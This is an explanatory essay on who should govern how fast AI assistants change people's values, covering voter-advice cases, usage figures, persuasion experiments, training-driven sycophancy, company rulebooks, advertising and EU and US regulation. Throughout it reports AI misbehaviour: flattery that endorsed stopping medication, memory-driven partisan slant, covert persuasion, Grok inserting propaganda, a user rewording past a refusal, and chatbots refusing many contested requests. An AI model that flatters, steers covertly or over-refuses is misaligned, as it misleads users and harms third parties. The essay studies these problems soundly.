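# Who should control how fast AI assistants change the way people form values

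## How AI assistants enter people's moral and political thinking

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or writing aid built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. People use assistants mostly to look things up and get work done, but they also ask them about politics, right and wrong, and how to live. The answers can affect value formation, which is how a person comes to hold, revise or drop views about what is right, good or worth pursuing. Gabriel and Manzini (2024), of Google DeepMind, warned in *The ethics of advanced AI assistants* that assistants could come to influence "the goals people pursue". Parents, churches, schools and newspapers have always had that kind of influence, but an assistant differs in its reach because one company can change the answers that hundreds of millions of people get, all at once. Companies and their customers, governments,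 individual users, and citizens acting together are the candidates for controlling how fast this influence grows.

### One ballot in Los Angeles

In 2026 Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles County, photographed her primary ballot and asked Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, whom to vote for. Her case opens a New York Times story that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran, as *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026). Claude first refused, because Anthropic trains it to avoid political answers that could expose a bias. Taylor then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with strategic voting. Claude gave her voter guides and described each race. For mayor, it recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman as the way to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt.

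Direct advice is the easiest form of influence to see, and it appears to be rare. Just before the November midterms, a Princeton research group put election questions to ChatGPT through the accounts of 160 users in five states with close Senate races. The Algorithms+Elections Project's preliminary write-up, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), reports outright recommendations in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

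Selection of facts is harder to spot. Taylor read the guides that Claude linked to, but she had no list of the ones it left out. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the Times that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Taylor also framed the mayor's race as a problem of stopping Pratt, and Claude's advice kept to that framing. If the reply had started with which candidate she most wanted to govern the city, she might have reached a different decision. An assistant can also suggest wording. Someone who has one draft a post explaining their vote may publish reasons they had never thought of, and then feel bound to defend them.

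The last route is sycophancy, the term researchers use for an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. David Rand of Cornell University, who studies AI persuasion, said in the same story that AI tends to mirror users' biases. The Princeton group tested something close to this by asking ChatGPT every question twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two other language models rated the slant of each answer from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican). With memory on, answers leaned towards the user's own party by roughly a tenth of a point on average, but some moved much further. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy, for example, got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it. The sources and tone hardly differed between the two settings, so the group attributes the slant to what the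 answers emphasised.

Some users want an assistant to reflect the values they already hold. In Astral Codex Ten's *Use AI This Election*, the blogger tells Claude his political leanings and favourite writers before asking about each race. On one view, matching candidates to a voter's existing convictions leaves those convictions unchanged, so neither his values nor Taylor's changed. By contrast, a student who asks an assistant whether to report a friend for cheating has not settled how much loyalty should count against fairness, and an answer that leans one way helps settle it.

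### Persuasion, manipulation and the space between

Deliberation means weighing reasons, alone or with others, before settling a moral or political question. Even the people who use assistants can find it unclear whether the assistants help them deliberate or replace their deliberation. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore Democrat in the Times story, used an assistant to cut his research from about 20 hours to one, but still checked some of the links. Robert Siebelink, who had 61 candidates for governor of California to choose from, said it was the most informed voting he had ever done. Chris Johnson in Atlanta, who used to work through the local paper, "felt a bit lazy" and wasn't sure everything was correct.

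Persuasion changes someone's mind by offering reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation does so by bypassing or deceiving their judgement. If an assistant tells the student that other pupils lost places to the cheat, and that is true, the student can check it and decide how much it matters, but inventing those pupils would be manipulation.

Most real cases lie between these. Suppose the pupils are real, but the reply leaves out that the friend has already confessed. Every sentence is true, but the reply is still misleading. Intention is also a poor way to sort the cases, since a sycophantic answer can mislead even if no one at the company wanted it to. Cases are harder still to judge when the company's influence is hidden. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which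 was crude enough for people to notice. But if a company instructs an assistant to slip a sound argument for a policy into a chat about household budgets, the user can evaluate the argument without knowing why it appeared. Researchers therefore often classify persuasion by what they can observe. They call it overt when the conversation is openly about changing a view, and covert when arguments are slipped into a conversation about something else.

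### How many people ask, and about what

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people, found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, and that 24% used them daily. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion active users worldwide by OpenAI's count, after gaining 200 million in two months.

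Politics makes up a small part of this use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% someone asked whom or what to vote for. These shares rose as the vote approached. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations touched on politics, broadly defined, and more than 5% on elections or voting. Users were much more likely to want help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures, which get little other coverage.

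These figures cover a small and probably unusual group. Epoch AI, a research institute, and the pollster Ipsos found that 3.0% to 4.4% of US adults used Claude in a given week in March and April 2026. OpenAI and Google also share some usage data with researchers, but commenters on Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an independent analysis, pointed out that neither company's data has quite the same information about politics. Surveys about AI assistants in general give very different results depending on their wording. Pew found that 8% of US adults had used AI for election information, while the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center found that 40% had.

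There is even less data on people's use of chatbots for personal and moral advice. The nearest published figure is from Pew's survey, in which 10% of adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. This is a poor measure because it includes people who wanted comfort after a bad day and misses anyone who asked about a dilemma at work but thought of it as a work task.

A topic that comes up in a small share of conversations can still reach a large share of people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot bring up one policy whenever it could do so naturally. The chatbot did so in only 3.4% of conversations, but 60% of participants encountered the topic at least once over the eight weeks.

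### What makes up the pace

Pace means how quickly assistants change the way a population forms values. It depends on how many people use assistants (adoption), the share of people or conversations in which an assistant has any influence on a question (exposure), the effect of each conversation, and the share of an opinion change that remains later (retention).

Researchers report effects in percentage points or standard deviations. If support for a policy rises from 40% to 45%, it has risen by 5 percentage points. When people answer on a scale, researchers usually use the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around their average. Velez and colleagues report both units for one field experiment, a randomized study of people using a product in close to ordinary conditions. The experiment concerned universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. One group's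 chatbot argued covertly against each user's view for eight weeks, and another group had a single overt conversation at the end.

On the five-point opinion scale, one standard deviation was about 1.4 points. The overt conversation moved the average by 0.49 points, or 0.36 standard deviations, as if every second person had shifted one step, and it moved votes on a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. The covert arguments moved the average by 0.05 points, or 0.034 standard deviations, as if one person in twenty had shifted one step, and moved votes by about 1 percentage point. How many votes a given shift changes depends on how many people sit near the line between no and yes. The Princeton group found that ChatGPT's answers slanted towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, but that figure is based on the spread of ChatGPT's answers rather than of people's opinions.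 The group did not measure whether readers' opinions moved.

Multiplying the four components gives a rough estimate of the average shift in people's views. Suppose half of adults use assistants, a tenth of those users discuss some policy with one in a given month, each conversation moves them by 0.36 standard deviations, and 60% of the change lasts. The average shift across all adults is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.36 × 0.6, or about 0.01 standard deviations a month. The one-tenth figure is invented. The 0.36 comes from a chatbot instructed to argue, so an ordinary assistant presumably shifts views less. The 60% comes from a side test by Velez and colleagues on attitudes to social media, where an effect of 0.168 standard deviations shrank to 0.101 after three weeks.

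Each component can change while the others stay the same. Adoption in the United States rose by half in under two years, which would have raised the pace even if no assistant's answers had changed. Page design affects exposure. After five weeks, only a third of the participants in the covert group had encountered the topic, so Velez and colleagues added an economics story to the chatbot's daily digest and some suggested conversation topics to its home page. Three weeks later, the share was 60%. The effect per conversation depends partly on how much the assistant argues. The covert mentions had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Retention could rise if an assistant with a memory kept returning to a subject, though that is a guess.

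The multiplication does not always hold. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but their views shifted no more. People who bring up politics themselves are also likely to be the most engaged and the hardest to persuade. Assistants may also influence people indirectly. *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »* (Badouard, 2026) cites the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld, who found in the 1950s that media influence opinion mainly through "opinion leaders" whom others in their circle listen to. If that holds for assistants, counting users misses everyone who hears an assistant's answer from a friend.

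### Direction and reversibility

The objection that AI assistants change people's values too fast is separate from the objection that they change them for the worse, which depends on which values gain. Two assistants could move opinion equally fast, one nudging all users towards the same party and the other nudging each user further towards their own. In the second case the national average might not move, so a survey that tracked only the average would show no change while the country polarised. Velez and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how far each participant moved in the direction the chatbot had argued.

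Reversibility is whether people can undo a change if they later decide they don't want it. It is separate from retention. Taylor's view of Bass and Raman may have faded within the month, but she could not take back her vote. Slow changes can also be hard to reverse. If voters stop reading local papers because an assistant is quicker, and the papers close, voters can no longer use them to check an answer.

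### Who sets the pace now

A few developers have most of the control over how fast AI assistants change the way people form values. In a Pew survey, 44% of US adults used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot and 14% Meta AI, so decisions at four companies affect nearly everyone who uses a chatbot.

AI companies shape their assistants most deeply through training. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) sets "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced" political answers as the goal, and the company alone decides what counts as balanced in Claude's training. Defaults also matter because few people change them. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes building official voting information into ChatGPT before the midterms, and users got it without asking. Search engines go further by placing AI summaries above their results, and 60% of US adults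 read them. ChatGPT also draws on earlier conversations by default, even where the user never asked it to remember anything.

Price and release dates affect how many people use AI assistants. Bloomberg figures in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* suggest that only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays, so ending free access could quickly shrink its audience. OpenAI also chose when to release ChatGPT to the public. It did so in 2022, and by the next year 18% of US adults had used it.

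The developers' control is incomplete. Users can switch memory off or, like Taylor, reword a question until the assistant stops refusing. Campaign strategists have started publishing material in formats that chatbots favour, such as bullet points. Velez and his two co-authors ran their covert campaign by writing their own instructions for two existing models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek V3.2 is an open-weight model, which means its parameters are public and anyone with the hardware can run and alter it without asking the developer.

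Developers hold most of the evidence on how often AI assistants touch on moral or political questions. Anthropic let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. People without such access have to rely on surveys or recruit volunteers, as the Princeton group did.

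In Pew's survey, 63% of Americans said AI in general is advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly. But 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none in the government to regulate it well, so neither is an obvious choice to control the pace.

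## The case for leaving the pace to companies and their customers

People can favor leaving the pace to the market without trusting AI companies. They argue that nobody knows how quickly assistants should affect what people value, and that the best way to find out is to let companies try different things while customers compare the results and stop using the assistants they dislike.

### Trial, error and open argument

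Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that new technologies should be lawful by default, and that anyone who wants to stop one should first show that it will do serious harm. He thinks courts, rivals and bad publicity can deal with most problems once they appear. Regulators who write a rule beforehand have to guess what the problems will be, and nobody can count the useful products the rule kept off the market. Thierer has since used the argument against proposals to license advanced AI models.

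The argument is strongest where forecasts are poor. If a regulator in 2023 had capped how often an assistant could discuss politics with each user, the best evidence available would have been survey experiments, in which researchers pay people to have a persuasive conversation. The cap would have been based on the larger effects found in those experiments, because Velez and colleagues did not show until 2026 how much weaker covert steering is.

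Delay also does harm. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, predicted in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that everyone would have a patient AI tutor, mentor and adviser. If he is even partly right, slowing assistants down hurts people who have nobody else to ask. Many voters, for example, have no well-read friend who could stand in for Claude on a judicial race that no newspaper covers.

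The case also draws on a much older argument. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people correct their errors by hearing them contradicted, and that even a true opinion loses its meaning if nobody challenges it. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes later compared this to a market in which ideas compete for acceptance. Jacob Mchangama, who runs a free-speech institute at Vanderbilt University, applies this tradition to chatbots. In 2024 he and Jordi Calvet-Bademunt reported that leading chatbots had refused more than 40% of their 140 requests for content on contested subjects. They see a danger in assistants withholding arguments, and a rule meant to slow an assistant's influence could lead it to withhold more.

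OpenAI has taken up the same ideas. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it embraced "intellectual freedom", meaning that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it argued for wide access to AI and against leaving its benefits or control to a few.

Mill's mechanism depends on there being an opponent, though. If a politician makes a false claim on television, a rival can answer it the same evening, but no rival will know about it if an assistant makes the same claim in a private chat. The user can ask for the other side or put the question to a second assistant, but has to think of doing so.

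Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid steering opinion. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot that brings up politics unprompted, as Grok did with its claims about South Africa, risks being caught and used less, and that overt persuasion is more likely to provoke a consumer backlash. Participants in their experiment did view the covertly persuasive chatbot less favorably. This is probably the best evidence for the market case, because it suggests that customers can punish a company for steering them even when they don't know it is doing so.

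### The rules companies write for themselves

Leaving the pace to companies would still leave some rules in place, since the largest developers already publish their own. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized it around five values: faithfulness to what people intend, which it treats as the foundation, limiting harm, honesty and openness, support for people's own choices, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

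A model that looks past someone's words to their values might start deciding for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's answer that a model that privately decides what a person really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". In OpenAI's example, the model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of that regret as the user's decision. By the same rule, if a student asks whether to report a friend for cheating, the model should help her see what she has overlooked and then let her make up her own mind.

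The Spec's default on steering opinion is objectivity. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. In the Princeton group's election test, ChatGPT's answers leaned slightly towards the user's party when memory was on, which suggests that it made some such inferences anyway. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

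Anthropic relies less on rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, the company says it mostly prefers to cultivate good judgement, because it wants Claude to behave well in situations that no rule covers. It concedes that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate. Anthropic asks Claude to keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself by default, much as most professionals do when they deal with the public. It also argues that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

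Moral advice is harder to specify. Anthropic wants Claude to treat ethics as an open field of inquiry and to help people reason well by their own standards. But *Claude's Constitution, and AI News for Philosophers*, a philosopher's review, objects that the constitution contains surprisingly little guidance on how Claude should carry out moral inquiry, which might affect its behaviour more than a list of values does. The review makes a similar complaint about "wellbeing". Philosophers disagree over whether wellbeing consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or certain objective goods, and unless Anthropic picks one view or openly accepts several, Claude could appeal to whichever suits the answer it is giving. A customer might then find that two assistants both promise to care about their wellbeing but give opposite advice on whether to leave a dull, well-paid job.

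Microsoft's rules are the least developed. It published a draft code for its in-house models in September 2026. After interviewing Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, Reuters described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models in *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The draft runs to 37 pages and should guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). It concentrates on human control, and bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Those rules are worthwhile, but an assistant could follow both and still push its users towards one political party.

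### Who can change the rules, and who checks them

OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the outer limits. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can direct them within those limits, and users can direct them within whatever the developers allow. The level of a principle determines whether a customer can change it. A user can override a user-level principle just by asking, but no user can override root-level instructions, which come only from the Spec.

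The October revision shows how easily the company can alter the rest. In whole sections of the previous version, OpenAI asked the model to love humanity and to be curious. It removed those sections and described the change as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Whoever is right, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's intended character by editing a document. It then asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

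Customers also need to know whether an assistant follows its published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against such rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, averaging 84% on Anthropic's constitution of the time. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but scored lower on some key points, including avoiding political manipulation. Newer models have replaced these, so the scores are now mostly useful for showing that outsiders can do this kind of audit.

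Developers themselves test models for political neutrality. In October 2025 OpenAI published a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political directions, and estimated that under 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. A month later Anthropic released a test of 1,350 pairs of matching requests from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A grading model checked whether the assistant had handled both requests with the same care. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

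A market needs companies to publish their rivals' results as well as their own, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a table in which two rivals beat its own model. But Anthropic chose the topics and used another Claude model as the grader. The method also misses slant that depends on the user. An assistant that writes two equally careful essays when it knows nothing about the user may still lean left for a Democrat and right for a Republican once it remembers who they are.

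### How approval turns into flattery

The market case assumes that companies succeed by giving customers what is good for them. Sycophancy is the clearest reason to doubt this, and it can arise without anyone intending it.

Developers train assistants partly on human approval. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any answer. In the usual formula, if answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a person picks A is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

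Suppose people choose a flattering answer over an otherwise equally good honest one 55% of the time. The reward model learns a score gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training then pushes the assistant towards whatever scores higher, rather than reproducing the 55:45 split. At the mathematical optimum, it multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the assistant's original behaviour. If β is 0.05, an invented but plausible value, the odds rise about 55-fold. An assistant that used to flatter half the time would then do so about 98% of the time. This example exaggerates the effect, because real training stops short of the optimum and real answers differ in many ways, but it shows how a slight preference among users can become a strong habit in an assistant.

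People do tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues analysed human preference data that Anthropic had collected and found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made ChatGPT more sycophantic. It praised terrible business ideas and applauded a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, so the company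 went ahead.

Defenders of the market can rightly point out that public ridicule of the flattering update led to a fix within days, faster than any regulator would have acted. But the update was absurd enough to ridicule, and a version half as flattering might still be running. Customers can also push companies in the wrong direction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a warmer companion, and the company quickly brought the old model back for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

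The best experiments on how flattery affects people's judgement are in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first asked 11 leading models for personal advice and found that the models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

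The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and read either a flattering or a more critical AI answer. In the second, about 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it live with one of two versions of a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers higher, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Both groups described their chatbot as objective about equally often.

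The researchers measured these attitudes straight after a single conversation and did not check who later apologised. They also compared two versions written to differ, so the gap between them doesn't show how much harm an ordinary assistant does. Still, together the results weaken the market case. If users prefer the assistant that makes them worse at settling quarrels, a company competing for their approval has a reason to supply it, and a company that trains the flattery out may lose them to a rival.

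Repeated use may compound the effect. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* describes feedback loops in which long conversations keep validating a person's views, and Georgetown Law warns of serious harm to users already struggling with their mental health.

An assistant's advice about a quarrel also affects the other person, who never chose the assistant. If it persuades you not to apologise to your sister, she bears much of the harm, but she can't cancel your subscription. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argued in an interview published in *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants* (Hendrix, 2024) that developers who never ask who is harmed by a benefit can justify any design that gives paying customers something they want. Economists call such harms externalities, and even keen defenders of markets usually accept that competition alone won't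 remove them.

### Advertising enters the conversation

In January 2026 OpenAI announced it would test ads in ChatGPT, and in February it began showing them to adults in the United States on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It promised to label the ads and keep them separate from the answers, and said advertisers would not influence what ChatGPT wrote or see people's conversations. It also said it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics, and would not optimise ChatGPT for the time people spent in it.

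Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, so someone else has to cover the cost of their answers. If OpenAI restricted the free plan, the users with the least money would lose the most.

The promises seem well chosen but are hard to check from outside. Users can see whether an ad is labelled, but not whether the company dropped a training change because it shortened conversations and so left less room for ads. Ads can also influence values without changing the assistant's answer. Someone who asks how to fit work around caring for an elderly parent might get a balanced reply with an ad for a care home underneath. The question isn't obviously about health or politics, but the ad favours one answer to it.

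Anthropic announced in *Claude is a space to think* (2026) that Claude would stay free of ads. It argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would tempt a company to maximise how long people stay and how often they return. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscriptions, so the decision cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI. The search company Perplexity, which had tried ads early, also moved away from them out of concern for users' trust. Google's Demis Hassabis said in January that there were no plans for ads in the Gemini app, although Google already sold them around AI answers in its search engine. Microsoft has shown ads in its chatbot since 2023, and since December 2025 Meta has used what people tell Meta AI to choose their ads on Facebook and Instagram in most countries.

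Competition has given people who dislike ads a choice between using Claude's free plan and paying for ChatGPT. The choice helps only those who know about it, but on advertising the market has done roughly what its defenders said it would.

### Variety and the cost of leaving

Competition protects people's values best if the competing assistants differ. The research organisation Forethought argues in *The importance of AI character* that the best world probably has AI systems with many different characters. Assistants already vary somewhat. The Guardian's *From ‘nerdy’ Gemini to ‘edgy’ Grok* contrasts a ChatGPT that gushes about loving humanity with a sarcastic Grok, and presents the Chinese model Qwen as a political propagandist ready to lie.

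The assistants may be more alike than they seem. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues gave open-ended requests to dozens of models from different companies. When they asked 25 of them for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, nearly all the answers were versions of time as a river or time as a weaver. Developers train on much the same text from the web, with similar methods, and raters reward similar answers. Moral advice may vary more than metaphors do, but on politics the developers are converging on purpose. Most of the large American ones now aim for even-handedness, and the top three models in Anthropic's test scored within two points of each other. That is reassuring if you worry about propaganda, but if you think the shared idea of balance is mistaken, switching companies won't help you avoid it.

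The market is also concentrated. ChatGPT has far more American users than any rival, and Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, so a person who switched from one to the other may still be using a similar model.

Leaving an assistant has become harder in one way, because assistants now remember their users. A person who has spent a year telling ChatGPT about their work, marriage and health can take only some of that history elsewhere. When Velez and colleagues recruited people for their experimental chatbot, they asked those who already used AI to have their usual assistant write a handoff document describing their preferences for the new one. Over the four weeks before the main experiment, participants' average trust in the new chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, and their rating of the experience from 3.75 to 3.90. The researchers were paying them, and a summary is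 not a full history, but it seems that people can settle into an unfamiliar assistant within a month.

Attachment may be the greater obstacle. In the interview with Hendrix, Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind said that users who confide in a humanlike assistant can become so emotionally entangled that they are very reluctant to stop. The protests over GPT-4o fit his description. An assistant is also best placed to influence the values of people who are attached to it, so the users whose threat to leave matters most to the market case are probably the least likely to carry it out.

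A company that wants to slow down also risks losing customers to a faster rival. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that when Microsoft published its draft code, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were all calling for slower AI development. They were talking about AI development in general, and AI's influence on people's values was at most a small part of that. Even so, it is harder to argue that competition finds the right pace if several of the leading competitors think the pace is too fast.

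Defenders of the market can reasonably reply to much of this that a flawed assistant is still better than a flawed rule, because people can stop using the assistant. This assumes that customers can judge whether an assistant has been good for them. They can judge a restaurant, because a bad meal doesn't change their idea of good food. But an assistant that has gradually made someone more certain, or less inclined to apologise, may also have changed the standard they judge it by, and their satisfaction is then weak evidence that it has served them well.

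## The case for public regulation, and the fear that governments would misuse it

An assistant that changes its users' values also affects people who never chose it, because values show in how someone votes, raises children and treats employees. If assistants change how a million people vote, everyone lives under the government those people help elect. Neither the user nor the company pays for that effect, so neither has much reason to consider it when deciding how much to use an assistant or how quickly to spread one. The economist Arthur Pigou set out the standard argument about such costs in 1920, and governments have since used it to justify taxing or restricting pollution.

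All persuasion affects third parties, though. If your neighbour reads a convincing book and votes for a tax that you have to pay, you are worse off, but few people would want a regulator to slow the book's spread. Supporters of regulation need to point to some further wrong, such as deception, or influence that spreads faster than anyone can answer it. Perhaps the most convincing is damage to something people share. If chatbots put a local paper out of business, the people who still read it lose it too.

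Regulation could also help companies that would prefer to slow down but fear losing customers to a rival whose assistant flatters them more. Suppose two companies have 100 million users each, and either would lose 10 million to the other if it alone trained its assistant not to flatter. Both might prefer a market without flattery, but each does better by waiting for the other to act first. If a law required both to stop, neither would lose users to the other by doing so. The companies could try to agree privately, but an agreement between rivals to make their products less appealing might well break competition law.

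Another argument for public regulation is that legislators are accountable for their rules in ways that OpenAI is not for its Model Spec. A legislature has to pass its rules in public, courts can strike them down, and voters can replace the people who wrote them. But this works only while voters can judge the government independently, and a government with a say in how assistants answer political questions would have some influence over that judgment.

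### Rules on what an assistant says, and rules on how it works

Much depends on whether a law regulates what an assistant may say. A ban on criticizing the government would do so, as would a requirement to give both parties equal space. A content-neutral rule applies whatever opinion the assistant expresses. For example, a legislature might require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine, check their ages, remind them to take breaks, keep memory off until a user turns it on, or let outside auditors see usage data.

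These rules would affect different components of the pace at which values change. An age limit lowers adoption. Keeping memory off by default might lower retention, if assistants that return to a subject do make opinion changes last. An audit doesn't slow change by itself, but a legislature can't know whether there is a change to slow without one. Rules on content mostly affect the direction of change rather than its speed, so requiring every assistant to praise thrift wouldn't make people's values change more slowly.

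### Europe's ban on manipulation

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, in *Prohibited practices*, stresses that the conditions in Article 5(1)(a) are cumulative, so a case that fails any one of them falls outside the ban. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) breaks the text down in much the same way:

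1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys "subliminal, purposefully manipulative, or deceptive techniques".
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group.
4. They do so by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision.
5. People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
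6. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a company in Europe had its assistant argue covertly about a basic income, as Velez and colleagues' chatbot did. The company would probably meet the first three conditions, because it uses an AI system, hides its purpose and aims to change how people vote. It is less clear whether this impairs an informed decision, since users can evaluate each argument but don't know why it came up. Velez and colleagues' chatbot changed about one vote in a hundred, so some people made a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.

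The case then probably fails for lack of significant harm. A recital, one of the introductory passages that guide how courts read the Act, describes significant harms as "in particular" damage to "physical, psychological health or financial interests". A new opinion about basic income doesn't fit any of these categories. The words "in particular" allow for other harms, and a regulator might argue that covertly swinging an election harms everyone who voted in it, but the recital doesn't mention a change of values.

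Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's ban on manipulative AI applies even where nobody meant to manipulate. That could matter for sycophancy, which training can produce by accident. A chatbot that flattered someone into stopping their medication would come much closer than ordinary flattery to what the Act counts as harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Governments have more latitude than companies because, as DLA Piper notes, the Act's national security exception also covers the banned practices.

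The ban therefore has almost no effect on how fast AI assistants change the way people form values. It restricts the methods used to change people's minds, whichever way their minds change, and only where serious harm follows. The Act separately requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but people who open ChatGPT already know that.

### American states and the threat of pre-emption

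California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which the law defines as systems that give humanlike answers and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The definition leaves out customer-service bots, but a general assistant may well fall within it. Operators must have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Under the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, an operator that knows a user is a minor must also give a "clear and conspicuous notification to the user at least every three hours" suggesting a break. Operators must also report each year how many users they referred to crisis services, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

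Three hours leaves a lot of time for persuasion. The overt conversation in the basic-income experiment takes about a minute to read, so a teenager could get through many like it before the first reminder.

An earlier version of SB 243 went further, requiring reminders for every user at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, as the California State Assembly described it. It would also have restricted techniques for getting people to use a companion more, such as rewards at unpredictable intervals, which is much closer to a rule on pace. Legislators dropped that restriction and limited the break reminders to known minors. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires reminders for users of any age. The California Senate Judiciary Committee has since considered a follow-up bill on sexual material for minors, SB 300, which the industry group TechNet opposed.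 None of these measures affects the direction of anyone's political or moral views, and SB 243 barely affects the pace for adults in California.

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, and the Trump administration has tried for a year to pre-empt state AI rules. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and cut off some broadband funding for states with "onerous" ones. The states mostly continued regulating AI, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) found no federal statute in place at the end of November. Alan Butler, the director of EPIC, a privacy group, argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws by order.

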